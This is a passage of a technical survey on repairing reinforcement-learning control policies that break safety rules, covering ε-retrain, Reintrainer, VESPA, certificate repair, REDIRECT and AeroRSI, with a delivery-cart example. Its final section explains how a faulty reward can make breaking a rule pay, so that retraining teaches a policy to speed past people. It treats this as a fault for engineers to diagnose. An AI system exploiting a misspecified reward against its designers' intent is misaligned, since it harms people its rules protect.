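1. When the policy breaks the rule, the simulator returns a positive cost. The algorithm takes the state one step earlier and puts an interval of width ω around each of its features. The resulting box is a *retrain area*.
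2. The algorithm compares the new box with the stored ones. Two boxes are similar if, for every feature, their lower ends differ by at most β and so do their upper ends. It merges similar boxes into the smallest box that contains both, and otherwise stores the new box separately.
3. After each episode, the algorithm picks the next starting state. With probability ε this is a random state from a randomly chosen retrain area, and otherwise it is an ordinary starting state.
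4. The probability ε starts at 1 and falls linearly to a set minimum.

Suppose the delivery cart's state consists of its distance to the nearest person and its speed, scaled so that 5 metres and 2 metres per second each equal 1. The cart breaks its speed limit one step after being 3.1 metres from a person and moving at 1.4 metres per second, which is the state (0.62, 0.70). With ω = 0.02, the retrain area covers distances of 0.61 to 0.63 and speeds of 0.69 to 0.71. A second violation follows the state (0.61, 0.72). The ends of its intervals differ from those of the first area by at most 0.02, so with β = 0.03 the two areas merge into one that covers 3.0 to 3.15 metres and 1.38 to 1.46 metres per second. A violation at 1.8 metres per second would get its own area.

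A new box merges with an existing one only if both ends of every interval lie within β of the existing ends, so no merged area can be wider than ω + β in any feature. Merging also spreads restarts more evenly across different kinds of violation, because a hundred similar violations produce one area rather than a hundred.

In the experiments, ε fell to 0.5 over the first three quarters of training and then stayed there. About 69% of episodes therefore started from retrain areas (once there were any), and half still did at the end. In the proof's discussion, ε falls to zero, which eventually removes the extra starts, but ε did not reach zero in the settings that worked best.

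### A guarantee about reward

The theory extends a 2015 result for trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a training algorithm that limits how far each update may change the policy. Let ψ(π) be the expected total reward of policy π, and let L(π′) be an estimate of the reward of an updated policy π′, calculated from states that the old policy visited. Then

ψ(π′) ≥ L(π′) − C·D, with C = 4kγ/(1 − γ)².

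D is the largest difference between the old and new action probabilities in any state, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, and k is the largest *advantage*, the amount by which one action can beat the policy's average in the same state. If the estimated gain exceeds C·D, the update is certain to raise the reward. (The corollary in the ε-retrain paper prints 1 − γ² in the denominator, but its own lemma implies the square of 1 − γ.)

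Marzari and colleagues prove that the same inequality holds when both ψ and L are averaged over the two kinds of start, with weight 1 − ε on ordinary starts and ε on retrain areas, so the extra starts don't weaken the bound.

The inequality doesn't guarantee anything about the constraint, because it concerns reward, and violations affect the reward only if the designer subtracts a penalty for them. It also applies to the mixed starts, whereas the policy will run from ordinary ones. With ε = 0.5, suppose an update raises the reward from retrain areas from 40 to 60 and lowers the reward from ordinary starts from 100 to 95. The average rises from 70 to 77.5, although the policy now does worse from ordinary starts.

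The bound is also of little use for the updates in the experiments. With their discount factor of 0.99 and target divergence of 0.01, an update that reaches the target has a penalty C·D of at least 396k, while the estimated gain can't exceed k/(1 − γ) = 100k. According to a footnote in the paper, the theory does not hold for most practical algorithms of this kind. The case for ε-retrain therefore depends on the experiments.

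### Results on four tasks

The four tasks were controlling two simulated running robots with speed limits (the one-legged Hopper and the half-cheetah), managing a power grid within operating limits, and steering a wheeled robot among obstacles without a map. Marzari and colleagues used TRPO, the less computationally demanding proximal policy optimisation (PPO), and a *Lagrangian* version of each, which raises the penalty on violations while the average level of violation exceeds its limit and lowers it otherwise. They trained each of these four algorithms 50 times per task with ε-retrain and 50 times without it, for 1,600 runs in total.

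With plain TRPO and PPO, ε-retrain reduced the cost on both running robots and on the grid. It also reduced the running robots' reward, as expected when reward grows with speed. In navigation, it improved both reward and cost with PPO, while with TRPO it increased reward and left the final cost about the same.

For the Lagrangian versions, the table gives the share of training steps in violation of the constraint, first without ε-retrain and then with it.

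| Algorithm | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Power grid | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, Lagrangian | 57% → 4% | 33% → 0% | 44% → 59% | 46% → 44% |
| TRPO, Lagrangian | 51% → 25% | 17% → 0% | 58% → 79% | 64% → 56% |

ε-retrain helped a lot on the running robots and a little in navigation, but violations became more common on the grid. By the end of training, every Lagrangian version met its limits, and on the running robots the Lagrangian versions without ε-retrain earned more reward. For those robots, the restarts mainly made training safer, which matters less if training takes place in a simulator.

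For navigation, the researchers also ran the exact violation counter described earlier on three retrain areas they chose. They computed the share of each area in which the final policy commands a speed that would cause a collision. The table gives the results without and with ε-retrain.

| Algorithm | Area 1 | Area 2 | Area 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.012% → 0.007% | 0.017% → 0.011% | 0.59% → 0.22% |
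| TRPO | 0.015% → 0.014% | 0.69% → 0.67% | 0.8% → 1% |
| PPO, Lagrangian | 0.013% → 0.006% | 0.05% → 0% | 0.1% → 0.012% |
| TRPO, Lagrangian | 0.00005% → 0.0004% | 0.012% → 0.007% | 0.58% → 0.46% |

The share fell in 10 of the 12 comparisons, most clearly with PPO. The figures are averages over all runs without error ranges, so the small differences for TRPO may be noise. They are also shares of volume rather than of visits. Since the areas came from ε-retrain's training runs, the test covers the kind of state those policies had trained in.

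All of these policies learned from scratch, with or without restarts. None of the experiments repaired a finished policy that had begun to fail and compared its violation rate before and after.

### Reintrainer: changing the reward instead of the start

Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, present Reintrainer, which begins with a formally stated property. In the Mountain Car task, a car must build up momentum to climb out of a valley. The property says that when the car is near the bottom (position −0.6 to −0.4) and moving right at speed (velocity 0.03 to 0.07), it must not accelerate to the left. Training then repeats this loop:

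1. Train the policy for several epochs.
2. Have a verifier check every property. If it proves them all and training has converged, stop.
3. Otherwise, measure the *gap*, the distance between the stated property and the strictest version that the policy does satisfy.
4. Measure the *density* of each state feature, meaning how much the policy's output can change when that feature moves slightly at the edge of the property's region.
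5. Use the gap and the densities to set penalties for the next round.

Suppose a property requires an output above 0 for every positive input. The verifier tries weaker versions of the property and finds that the policy's output is only guaranteed to be above −5, so the gap is 5. If that bound later improves to −2, the gap shrinks to 2, although the policy still violates the original property.

The penalty is larger for violations deep inside the region. With equal densities, a position of −0.50, in the middle, scores 1, and −0.41, near the edge, scores 0.1. The velocity score depends only on distance from the lower limit, because 0.07 is the car's top speed. A velocity of 0.05 scores 0.5. Combining the two scores gives √(1² + 0.5²)/2 ≈ 0.56 for a violation in the middle and √(0.1² + 0.5²)/2 ≈ 0.25 for one near the edge. If the output is more sensitive to position than to velocity, position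 gets more weight. For properties that span several steps, the method passes part of the penalty back to earlier decisions. If the policy rarely breaks the property in training but the verifier still finds violations, Reintrainer can add some of these counterexamples to the training data.

On six standard control tasks, the verifier proved the stated property for every final Reintrainer policy. On three of them (Mountain Car, pole balancing and Tora, a cart on a spring), it rejected the policies trained by the ordinary algorithms and by Trainify, an earlier method that retrains on counterexamples. Reintrainer's average reward matched or slightly exceeded that of the ordinary algorithms. Its training took up to 16 times as long and was not always safer. On a pendulum task, Reintrainer's policy broke its property 400 times during training, compared with 68 for the ordinary algorithm's.

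The evidence that feature importance helps is weak. Yang and colleagues repeated the pendulum training 20 times with each form of penalty. The average reward was −146.5 without a penalty, −148.6 with a penalty based on distance alone, −151.9 with the densities added, and −144.8 with the gap added as well. These differences are smaller than the variation between runs, and the ordinary algorithm already satisfied the property on this task.

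Yang and colleagues argue that their penalties leave the optimal policy unchanged because they approximate a form of reward adjustment known to have this effect. If that were exactly true, Reintrainer could not repair a cart that earns more reward by speeding, since speeding would remain optimal. The penalties may still work because they only approximate that adjustment, but the theory supports the method better where the rule and the task agree, as they do for the car in the valley.

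### Testing whether the restarts help

A policy may improve after targeted retraining simply because it has trained for longer. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of targeting from the effect of extra training. Its policies are decision trees, and the dynamics are known and deterministic. A verifier computes which states the policy can reach from all permitted starting states after each step, up to step 200. If some of the reachable states break the rule, the verifier traces them back to earlier states, and half of the episodes in the next round of training start from those earlier states. The comparison method runs the same loop with ordinary starts only. Both methods keep a retrained policy only if its verification results are good enough compared with the current policy's.

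| Task | Measure | Before | Ordinary starts | Half from counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing | Average steps proved safe | 63.8 | At least 85.2 | At least 92.7 |
| Pole balancing | Average reward | 496 | 477 | 423 |
| Mountain Car | Runs proved to reach the goal in time | 0 of 60 | 46 of 60 | 53 of 60 |
| Mountain Car | Average reward | 84 | 92 | 92 |

On pole balancing, the restarts achieved in two rounds what took ordinary starts ten. After three rounds, the restarts were ahead in 26 of 48 matched pairs and behind in 5. The verifier often ran out of memory after that, so the later figures are lower bounds. König and colleagues also show why ordinary training can miss such faults. One tree with a nearly perfect average reward failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starts.

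The result on Mountain Car is less conclusive. Both methods succeeded in 42 pairs, only the restarts in 11, and only ordinary starts in 4. If the methods were equally good and the pairs independent, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 4 would occur about 12% of the time. Most of the improvement there came from combining further training with the verifier's check, and any operator with a verifier could do that without restarts.

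On pole balancing, the restarts lowered reward from 496 to 423. König and colleagues suggest this happened because retraining stops each episode by step 200, while reward is measured over 500 steps. However, the comparison method had the same cut-off and lost less reward.

### Choosing the states to restart from

ε-retrain goes back one step from a violation, which is often too late. In the example above, the cart has only 10 centimetres left in which to brake. Practice there can teach it to brake hard and keep the violation short, but not to avoid it. König and colleagues go back 10 steps on pole balancing. On Mountain Car they go back all 200, because any earlier decision may be the reason the car misses its goal.

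Robotics researchers have faced the same choice when training humanoid robots to copy recorded human movements. In this work, failure means falling or straying too far from the recording, not breaking a safety rule. *BeyondMimic* (2025) divides each recording into one-second segments and starts more episodes in segments with high failure rates. *X-WBC* (2026) samples starting points from the four seconds before recent failures.

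In these systems, some segments are physically impossible because of recording errors. The policy fails there however long it trains, so these segments keep attracting restarts at the expense of the rest. *DexMimicAnything* (2026), which applies the approach to robot hands, permanently excludes segments with persistent failures, and *X-WBC* removes those with a failure rate of 98%. An operator with a safety rule should try earlier starting states before excluding a segment, since a place where the policy always fails may be the most important one to repair.

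Failures during training can also be a poor guide to where restarts are needed. Chen (2026) points out in *BlinkMimic* that the policy in training acts with added noise in a randomised simulator. Some restarts therefore go to segments that are too hard only under those conditions, while the policy gets no extra practice on segments where it fails only in deployment. To address this, Chen runs the deployment version of the policy through all the recordings at regular intervals. The method counts each failure towards the second in which it occurs and the ten seconds before it, and gives these places 15% of all restarts. The same argument applies to ε-retrain, whose restart areas come from violations in training. But the test of restarts based on deployment failures shows no clear gain. Over three runs each, training without them reached the target 8% sooner but had 18 late failures instead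 of 9.

Maps of violating states could also supply starting states. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) already uses such maps to train a safety certificate, though not a policy.

### Using restarts on a deployed policy

Engineers can't repeatedly place a hospital cart at speed in front of a patient, so they need a simulator or a machine that they can safely reset to a chosen state. Restoring that state also takes more information than the policy's observations contain. In *FailPoint-X*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) restored 384 recorded failures of a simulated robot arm exactly, but only because they had saved the simulator's internal state and the layout of the scene and could reconstruct the state of the gripper's controller. A real cart's log has a distance reading but not the direction the person was about to walk.

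Another difficulty is that sampling inside a retrain area changes 22 sensor readings independently, which can produce a combination that no real scene would give. *ConTrack* (2026) avoids this by restarting only from states that the current policy has reached. For the power grid, where nearby states can behave very differently, Marzari and colleagues set ω to zero and restarted from the exact states.

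The simulator must also include the drift. If the cart's brakes have worn but the simulator still has new ones, a restart at seven metres teaches the policy that braking there is early enough.

Since ε-retrain collects its areas during training, the operator of a deployed policy has to build new ones from logs. For the cart, the operator could find each violation, go back to the last moment when braking would have prevented it, and then form and merge boxes as before. These areas would reflect deployment conditions, as Chen recommends. There may be few of them at first, since the sequential test in the earlier example raised its alarm after only five or six violations, but the operator can collect more by running the policy in the updated simulator. If the rule has changed rather than the surroundings, the existing logs are enough, because the operator can check the old runs against the new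 limit.

The extra starts also change the states on which the policy trains. If all runs are equally long, the visitation distribution in training is

(1 − ε)·d + ε·d_R,

where d comes from ordinary runs and d_R from runs that start in retrain areas. Suppose the cart normally spends 30% of its time among pedestrians, but 90% in runs that start in retrain areas. With ε = 0.5, it spends 60% of its training there and may become too cautious elsewhere.

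A limit on average cost is distorted in the same way. Suppose the cart is allowed 20 fast steps per run and now takes 10 in ordinary runs but 70 in runs from retrain areas. With equal numbers of each, the training average is 40, so a Lagrangian algorithm keeps raising the penalty even though the deployed cart already complies. This may partly explain why the running robots earned less reward with ε-retrain. An operator can avoid the problem by using only ordinary runs to set the penalty and judge the repair.

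Other methods limit the distortion by restricting the extra starts. *RICE* (2024) restarts from states that an explanation method marks as critical. It worked best when these states made up 25% or 50% of starts, and did poorly at 0% and 100%. *X-WBC* caps the emphasis on any segment at 50 times the average failure rate and keeps 10% of sampling uniform. *DiPLO* (2026), a system for robots that walk while handling objects, chooses the starting point within each movement adaptively for the first 25,000 training iterations and uniformly after that, which is similar to reducing ε to zero.

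Li and colleagues measured how much performance a policy can lose when all its new training comes from failures. They used imitation learning rather than reinforcement learning, training the robot arm to copy people who had taken over during its failures. Success from restored failures rose to 51.9%, compared with 22.5% after the same amount of extra training on ordinary demonstrations. However, success from ordinary starts fell from 43.9% to 14.0%, partly because the arm had copied the human operator's slower movements. Drawing half of the training data from ordinary demonstrations reduced that loss from 30 to 16.5 percentage points, but it also lowered success from restored failures to 45.3%.

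## Repair from recorded failures: correcting one behaviour and keeping the rest

Restarting training near past violations gives a policy practice where it fails, but the policy still has to learn the right action from the reward. Another approach turns recorded failures directly into training targets. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, do this with a *safety certificate*, a learned function of the state. If this function satisfies certain conditions everywhere, the system never becomes unsafe.

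### How a certificate works

Their certificate is a barrier function B, like the one that Cao and colleagues monitor, but with the opposite sign, so high values are safe. It has three conditions:

1. B is at least 0 in every permitted starting state.
2. B is below 0 in every unsafe state.
3. Wherever B is at least 0, its rate of change plus B is also at least 0.

The third condition lets B fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so B can't cross zero. A system that starts with B at or above zero therefore never reaches an unsafe state.

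Suppose the delivery cart approaches a standing person at a speed v above 1 metre per second, and its brakes slow it by 0.5 metres per second each second. Then B = d − 2 − v² works, where d is the distance to the person. B is negative whenever the cart exceeds 1 metre per second within 3 metres of the person, and it stays constant under full braking. At a steady 2 metres per second, B falls by 2 each second, so the third condition fails once the cart is closer than 8 metres. A policy that starts braking at 7 metres fails the condition for half a second but never breaks the speed limit. If wear halves the braking power, the condition keeps failing after braking starts, which is more than two seconds before the cart crosses the 3-metre line too fast.

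### From flagged states to training data

Yu and colleagues built two monitors. CertPM flags a state if it is unsafe or violates one of the conditions. It estimates the rate of change of B from successive observations, so it needs no model of the dynamics. PredPM estimates how soon the system could reach a state that is unsafe or violates a condition if it accelerated in the worst possible way, and flags the current state if that time is too short.

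The flagged states form three training sets, one for each condition. Each set has a loss that is zero where its condition holds and grows with the size of the failure. For the third condition the loss is max(0, −(B′ + B)), where B′ is the rate of change of B. Since B′ depends on the policy's action, reducing this loss changes the policy as well as the certificate. Engineers can also keep the policy fixed and retrain only the certificate.

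The first test system was a simulated delivery drone flying among 1,024 others. Yu and colleagues monitored 1,000 flights, retrained the policy and the certificate together, and measured the results over 50 more flights.

| Source of the new training data | Flagged states | Time in safe states | Time with B at least 0 | Time third condition holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | – | 93.99% | 87.03% | 45.38% |
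| Unsafe states only | 878 | 96.61% | – | – |
| CertPM | 548 | 99.13% | 100% | 90.66% |
| PredPM, three settings | 146 to 1,000 | 98.67% to 99.09% | 100% | 90.11% to 91.67% |

CertPM reduced the time in unsafe states from 6.0% to 0.9%. Retraining on unsafe states alone reduced it only to 3.4%, with more flagged states. A likely reason for the difference is that the third condition can fail while there is still time to act.

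The second system was a ship among 32 others. Its policy was already safe almost 100% of the time, so Yu and colleagues repaired only the certificate. The certificate's conditions failed much less often afterwards, but the experiment provides no evidence about repairing the ship's behaviour.

The last two columns of the table are weaker evidence than the safety rate, because retraining can satisfy a condition by changing B instead of the behaviour. The third condition still fails about 9% of the time, so the repaired certificate does not prove safety. Yu and colleagues warn that a repaired policy could in principle be worse than the original, although they never saw this happen. They recommend the method for policies that are already safe at least 90% of the time.

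### Protecting what already works

Retraining only on flagged states leaves the rest of the policy's behaviour unprotected. Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*, define repair as fixing as many failing starting states as possible without losing any that already succeed. Their main example is an underwater vehicle that must stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipe for 30 seconds. They divided its starting states into 2,000 regions. A verifier proved 141 safe, and sampling found failures in 896.

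Their method makes small random changes to the network's parameters and searches for changes that improve runs from a failing region. It accepts a change only if every sampled run from the protected regions still succeeds. This repaired 730 of the 896 failing regions, and all 141 proved regions kept their proofs. Without this protection, the search also repaired 730 regions, but nine of the 141 proved regions lost their proofs. On Mountain Car, the method repaired 23.5% of the failing regions with protection and 36.1% without it, but the unprotected search broke 29 of the 366 proved regions. A gradient method with the same acceptance test found no acceptable change on either task.

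### Finding where a bad habit begins

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *REDIRECT*, repair robot policies that have copied a bad habit from people. A person steers a robot arm by remote control, and the policy learns to imitate the recorded actions, including any mistakes. In one task, the robot puts one cup inside another correctly but knocks it over on release. Each policy had learned from 100 normal demonstrations and 30 flawed ones. Somebody has to say which demonstrations are flawed, but not where the flaw begins. The method finds that moment in four steps:

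1. It lists the moments in a flawed demonstration at which a movement starts or reverses.
2. For each of these, it finds the 128 moments in normal demonstrations with the most similar joint positions and velocities. It keeps the four with the most similar camera images and picks the most typical of them as a reference.
3. It measures how far the next actions depart from those of the reference. The departure is the average of |a − a_ref| / r over the coming steps and all action dimensions, where r is the range of that dimension in normal demonstrations.
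4. It compares this departure with the usual differences between normal demonstrations, and selects the moment at which the departure rises most.

Dividing each action dimension's departure by its range removes the units, which makes it easier to work out how much each dimension contributes to a violation. Suppose a cart's speed is 0.8 metres per second above the reference, with a range of 2, and its steering is off by 0.12 radians, with a range of 1.2. The scaled departures are 0.4 and 0.1, and their average is 0.25. The separate values show that speed contributes more, but Zhang and colleagues use only the average. They look for the largest rise in departure rather than the largest departure because a mistake moves the robot to a different place, where its later actions may differ too.

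In 90 simulated demonstrations with a known flaw, the estimate was within five frames of the true moment in 74% of cases.

### Substituting a normal continuation

The method keeps the robot's observations around the selected moment but replaces the recorded actions with those of one normal demonstration. The policy learns to continue normally from the situation where it used to go wrong. Copying a single demonstration gave 90.3% success in simulation, compared with 87.7% for averaging four neighbours and 84.4% for choosing a new source at every step. Mixing demonstrations in either of these ways can produce a movement that appears in none of them.

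Each training update combines two gradients, g_edit from the corrected moments and g_keep from the normal demonstrations. The method first scales g_edit to 0.32 times the length of g_keep, which keeps the few corrections from dominating. If the two conflict, meaning that their inner product is negative, it replaces g_edit with

g_edit − (g_edit·g_keep / g_keep·g_keep) g_keep.

This removes the part of the correction that opposes g_keep. For example, if g_keep is (10, 0) and g_edit is (−1, 3), the correction becomes (0, 3). The protection isn't exact, because the optimiser rescales the step for each parameter afterwards, but only 9 of 2,250 steps pointed in a direction that would worsen the fit to the normal demonstrations.

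The simulated tasks were picking up, pushing and stacking cubes. The repair used 1% of the computation of full training and raised average success from 68.2% to 90.3%. Full training on normal demonstrations alone reached 93.1%, so the repair closed 88.8% of the gap. Ordinary fine-tuning on normal demonstrations, with the same amount of computation as the repair, reached 73.7% and closed 22.1% of the gap.

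Zhang and colleagues also ran the old and new policies from the same starting positions and computed two rates. The *repair rate* is the share of the old policy's failures in which the new policy succeeds, and the *regression rate* is the share of the old policy's successes in which the new policy fails.

| Training | Success | Repair rate | Regression rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 68.2% | – | – |
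| Corrections only | 39.0% | 33.4% | 58.6% |
| With normal demonstrations added | 86.0% | 75.5% | 8.5% |
| With scaling as well | 88.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% |
| With conflict removal as well | 90.3% | 81.2% | 5.0% |

Training on the corrections alone destroyed more than half of the behaviour that had worked. Adding normal demonstrations prevented most of this damage, while how the gradients were handled made a smaller difference. Success still reached 81.3% with corrections at randomly chosen moments, so their exact timing also matters less than one might expect.

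Mixed flaws were harder to repair. When the stacking demonstrations contained three kinds of flaw, success rose from 63.3% to 81.0%, with a regression rate of 12.7%. The method corrects only the largest departure in each demonstration.

Zhang and colleagues tested two kinds of policy on a real robot arm: ACT, a network that outputs short sequences of actions, and π0.5, a large pretrained robot model. The table gives the number of successes in 20 trials.

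| Task and policy | Original | Fine-tuning, same budget | REDIRECT | Trained on normal data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup, π0.5 | 2 | 2 | 17 | 19 |
| Cup, ACT | 5 | 9 | 18 | 20 |
| Towel folding, π0.5 | 2 | 5 | 15 | 16 |

Ordinary fine-tuning of π0.5 on the cup task reached 15 successes with four times the budget, so much of the advantage there is the smaller budget. With only 20 trials, 17 successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 64% to 95%. The real-robot tests did not measure regression, and policies with two to five successes before repair had little performance that could regress.

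### Trying out repairs before training on them

Copying a normal continuation requires a suitable recording. *AeroRSI* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) generates corrections instead. Its policy, first trained on expert demonstrations, flies a simulated drone using camera images and written instructions. After a failed flight, the method restores the simulator to a state between 1 and 16 actions before the end. It tries up to four alternatives sampled from the policy and three from simple rules, such as climbing, and the policy continues the flight after each one. An alternative becomes a training target only if, in two attempts, the flight gets safely past the original point of failure or lands successfully.

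Three rounds of this raised the success rate on 3,005 test routes from 46.4% to 67.5% and cut the collision rate from 38.6% to 19.1%. Testing the corrections before training on them improved the results. After one round, the success rate was 49.2% with untested rule-based corrections and 61.6% with those the policy had first completed.

Wu and colleagues train on these repairs together with states that need none. These retained states come from successful flights, and the target in each is the action the current policy already takes. They carry 20% of the training weight. Leaving them out of the first round barely changed the success rate (57.5% instead of 57.6%) but raised the collision rate from 29.5% to 32.0%. Without them, the policy turned too often, in 19.6% of its actions instead of 15.8%, because turns make up about 30% of the repairs.

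The damage was much smaller than in REDIRECT without normal demonstrations. This may be because the drone's 837 repairs came from many different places and were often actions the policy already considered, whereas the robot arm's corrections came from short stretches of 30 demonstrations.

### Leaving the rest exactly unchanged

Retained examples reduce side effects but can't rule them out, because each network parameter affects many states. Patching a frozen policy avoids this problem.

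*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for patching policies that divide the state space into cells and take one action in each. A verifier computes every state the system might reach. If any of these states is unsafe, the method looks for a better action one step earlier, and keeps moving back a step until it finds one that helps. The result is a list of cells with corrected actions, and the policy stays the same in all other cells.

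On a simulated docking task, one policy was unsafe in 24% of runs from its starting region. Correcting 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total, made it provably safe. On a car-following task, the method made all five policies provably safe. Another 200,000 steps of reinforcement learning on comparable neural networks made none of them fully safe and substantially reduced the reward in some runs. However, the proof requires an accurate model of the dynamics, and the tests covered only systems with few state dimensions.

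Li, Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Sequential Recovery Updates for Learned Controllers under Successful-Trajectory Preservation*, add recovery movements to controllers for simulated humanoid robots. A learned rule determines when a new movement takes over, and it must not trigger in any state of the recorded successful runs. They accept an update only if a replay reproduces all those runs exactly. In tests with 192 new disturbances, the updated controllers recovered from every disturbance the originals had handled, plus 62 that they had not.

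Without this protection, the controllers would have recovered from 33 more disturbances, but they would have failed on 11 others and on eight of the 83 protected runs. Exact replay also requires a deterministic simulator, and even then it covers only the recorded runs.

### What carries over to reinforcement learning

These policies differ in how they learned, both originally and during repair.

| Work | Original training | Source of the repair |
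|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Losses on the certificate's conditions | The same losses on flagged states |
| Zhang and colleagues | Human demonstrations | Normal demonstrations |
| Wu and colleagues | Expert demonstrations | Actions that passed scored test flights |
| Kresse and colleagues | Reward | A search guided by a verifier |

Of these four, only Kresse and colleagues started from policies trained by reward, and none repaired a policy that had drifted after release. The other three methods could be useful for reinforcement learning with some changes.

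Retained states are the easiest part to transfer. Their targets are the old policy's own actions, so they require neither demonstrations nor a reward. But engineers should take these states from compliant runs recorded after the drift began. If the cart's brakes have worn, older logs contain many safe runs in which the cart started to brake at 7 metres. That is now too late, and training on those runs would preserve the fault.

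Conflict removal works for any two losses, so g_edit could come from a loss that penalises violations and g_keep from a loss on the retained states. Gradients in reinforcement learning are noisy, though, so an estimate from a small batch may miss a real conflict or indicate one that doesn't exist.

Finding the moment of departure is harder. Compliant runs from the log could replace the normal demonstrations, but if the policy is frozen and deterministic, its actions in violating and compliant runs differ only after the states differ. The first departure may therefore be a sensible reaction to someone stepping into the corridor. If the compliant runs contain no better action to copy, engineers need alternatives from outside the policy, such as the drone's rule-based proposals, and an up-to-date simulator to test them.

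### Testing a repair

Testing a repair requires running the policy again from states where it used to fail and from states where it used to comply, and checking it against every other constraint.

The test should use new failing states, because a policy may have learned only the cases in its training data. Zhang and colleagues chose their settings on one set of 50 starting positions and tested on 100 others. The runs should also continue to the end of the task, because repairing an early failure can expose a later one. When Wu and colleagues let the original drone policy fly on after an accepted repair, it reached the target in only 57% of flights, although every repair had passed two shorter checks. On training routes where both the original policy and its first successor failed, the two points of failure were typically 40 metres apart, compared with 13 metres when one policy flew twice.

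For the states that used to comply, the acceptable regression rate depends on how often the policy fails. Let F be the old failure rate, R the repair rate and G the regression rate. The new failure rate is

F(1 − R) + (1 − F)G.

In the cube tasks, the failure rate F was about 32%, so a repair rate R of 81.2% easily outweighed a regression rate G of 5%. Suppose the cart breaks a rule in 2% of its deliveries. With the same R and G, repair would leave violations in 0.4% of deliveries and add new ones in 4.9%, raising the total to 5.3%. The repair reduces violations only if G is below FR/(1 − F), or about 1.7%. The operator can be about 95% confident that G is below that level if the repaired policy makes 180 fresh deliveries without a violation, each from a different start that used to comply. Some violations are also worse than others, so an operator may have to reject a repair that lowers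 the total.

A policy can appear to regress by chance. Wu and colleagues found that flying the same policy twice changed the outcome on about a quarter of the routes. If half of these changes are from success to failure and about half of all flights succeed, an unchanged policy would appear to regress on about 25% of the routes where it first succeeded. The operator should therefore run the old policy twice from the same starts as a control. Zhang and colleagues report no such control, so part of their 5% regression rate may be due to chance.

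To check whether a difference between two policies could be due to chance, Wu and colleagues count the routes on which only one of them succeeds. If the first policy alone succeeds on b routes and the second alone on c, then z = (b − c)/√(b + c) should lie between about −2 and 2 when the policies are equally good. Their final policy alone succeeded on 649 routes and a competing method alone on 330, which gives z = 10.2. The test detects only a net difference, so a repair that fixes 50 routes and breaks 50 others would give z = 0. The operator therefore still needs to check separately which routes the repair broke.

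It is best to decide how much loss to tolerate before seeing the results. Li and colleagues at first allowed no harm to any condition at any stage. After their main run on one robot failed this test, they allowed up to two harmed conditions and kept that limit for two repeat runs.

As in Particle World, a policy can pass every test run without being proven safe. One of Kresse and colleagues' car policies was safe in 1,000 sampled runs, yet the verifier found a possible collision after three steps. That collision may have been only an artifact of the verifier's cautious approximation, but changing 39 cells was enough to make the policy provably safe.

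The remaining test covers the constraints that the repair was not meant to affect. As the drone's collisions fell, the share of flights that ran out of time rose from 1.2% to 6.8%. In many repairs the drone also climbed over obstacles, so the median peak altitude rose from 10 to 36 metres. On a sample of 999 routes, a ceiling of 15 metres above the starting point cut the repaired policy's success rate from 66.4% to 49.7%, although this was still 13 points above the original policy under the same ceiling. An operator with an altitude limit would need to apply it when choosing repairs for training, since otherwise the policy learns to avoid collisions partly by breaking the limit.

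## Faulty rewards and faulty training data: tracing a violation to its cause

Retraining a policy in the states where it fails works only if the training signal there favours compliance. If a delivery cart gets more reward for speeding past people than for slowing down, extra training around people will make it speed more consistently. A policy that learns by imitation has the same problem if the people who demonstrated the task drove too fast. Engineers therefore need to find the cause of a violation before they retrain.

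| Fault | How to recognise it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | A compliant run earns more reward than the violating one, but the policy has not learned it | More training where the policy fails |
| Reward | The violating run earns more | Correct the reward, then retrain |
| Training data | The violations stop when the policy trains without certain examples | Remove those examples or give them less weight, then retrain |

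### When breaking the rule pays

Suppose the cart loses 0.1 points for every second a delivery takes, and 1 point each time it passes a group of people too fast. At release, people gather along 8 metres of its route. Passing them takes 8 seconds at 1 metre per second and 4 seconds at 2 metres per second. Speeding saves 0.4 points but loses 1, so the best policy slows down.

Then the hospital opens its new entrance, and people walk along 30 metres of the route. Speeding now saves 15 seconds, worth 1.5 points, and the penalty is still 1 point, so the cart gains half a point by breaking the limit. A frozen policy might still slow down here, but retraining it among the pedestrians would teach it to speed. The change in surroundings has made the reward faulty, even though nobody edited it.

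A penalty above 1.5 would solve the problem until the crowd grew again, so it is safer to penalise every fast decision. At 2 metres per second, the cart makes five decisions per metre and saves half a second per metre, worth 0.05 points. A penalty above 0.01 per decision therefore outweighs the gain from speeding, however long the crowd is.

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, derive a sufficient penalty for tasks that end when the agent reaches either a goal or an unsafe state. In their simplest example, the agent loses 1 point per step, the goal is two steps away and the unsafe state is one step away. If entering the unsafe state costs only the usual point, the unsafe route totals −1 and the safe one −2, so the best policy heads for the unsafe state. The penalty has to exceed 2. In general, it has to exceed

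(R_max − R_min) × D / C,

where R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards for a step, D is the longest expected time to finish, and C measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely. In the example this is 1 × 2 / 1 = 2. If a slippery floor raised D to 3 and lowered C to 0.5, the threshold would rise to 6, so a penalty that was large enough at release can become too small.

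Very large penalties slow down learning. According to *CSPO* (2026), a smooth penalty, such as the square of the excess, typically enforces a limit exactly only as its coefficient goes to infinity. Squaring a small excess makes the penalty tiny, so the reward gained by slightly exceeding the limit can still outweigh it.

Engineers can check whether a reward is at fault by using it to score two runs when any reasonable person would agree which is better. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) compares a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. The crash scored higher under seven of the nine published driving rewards for which the comparison could be calculated.

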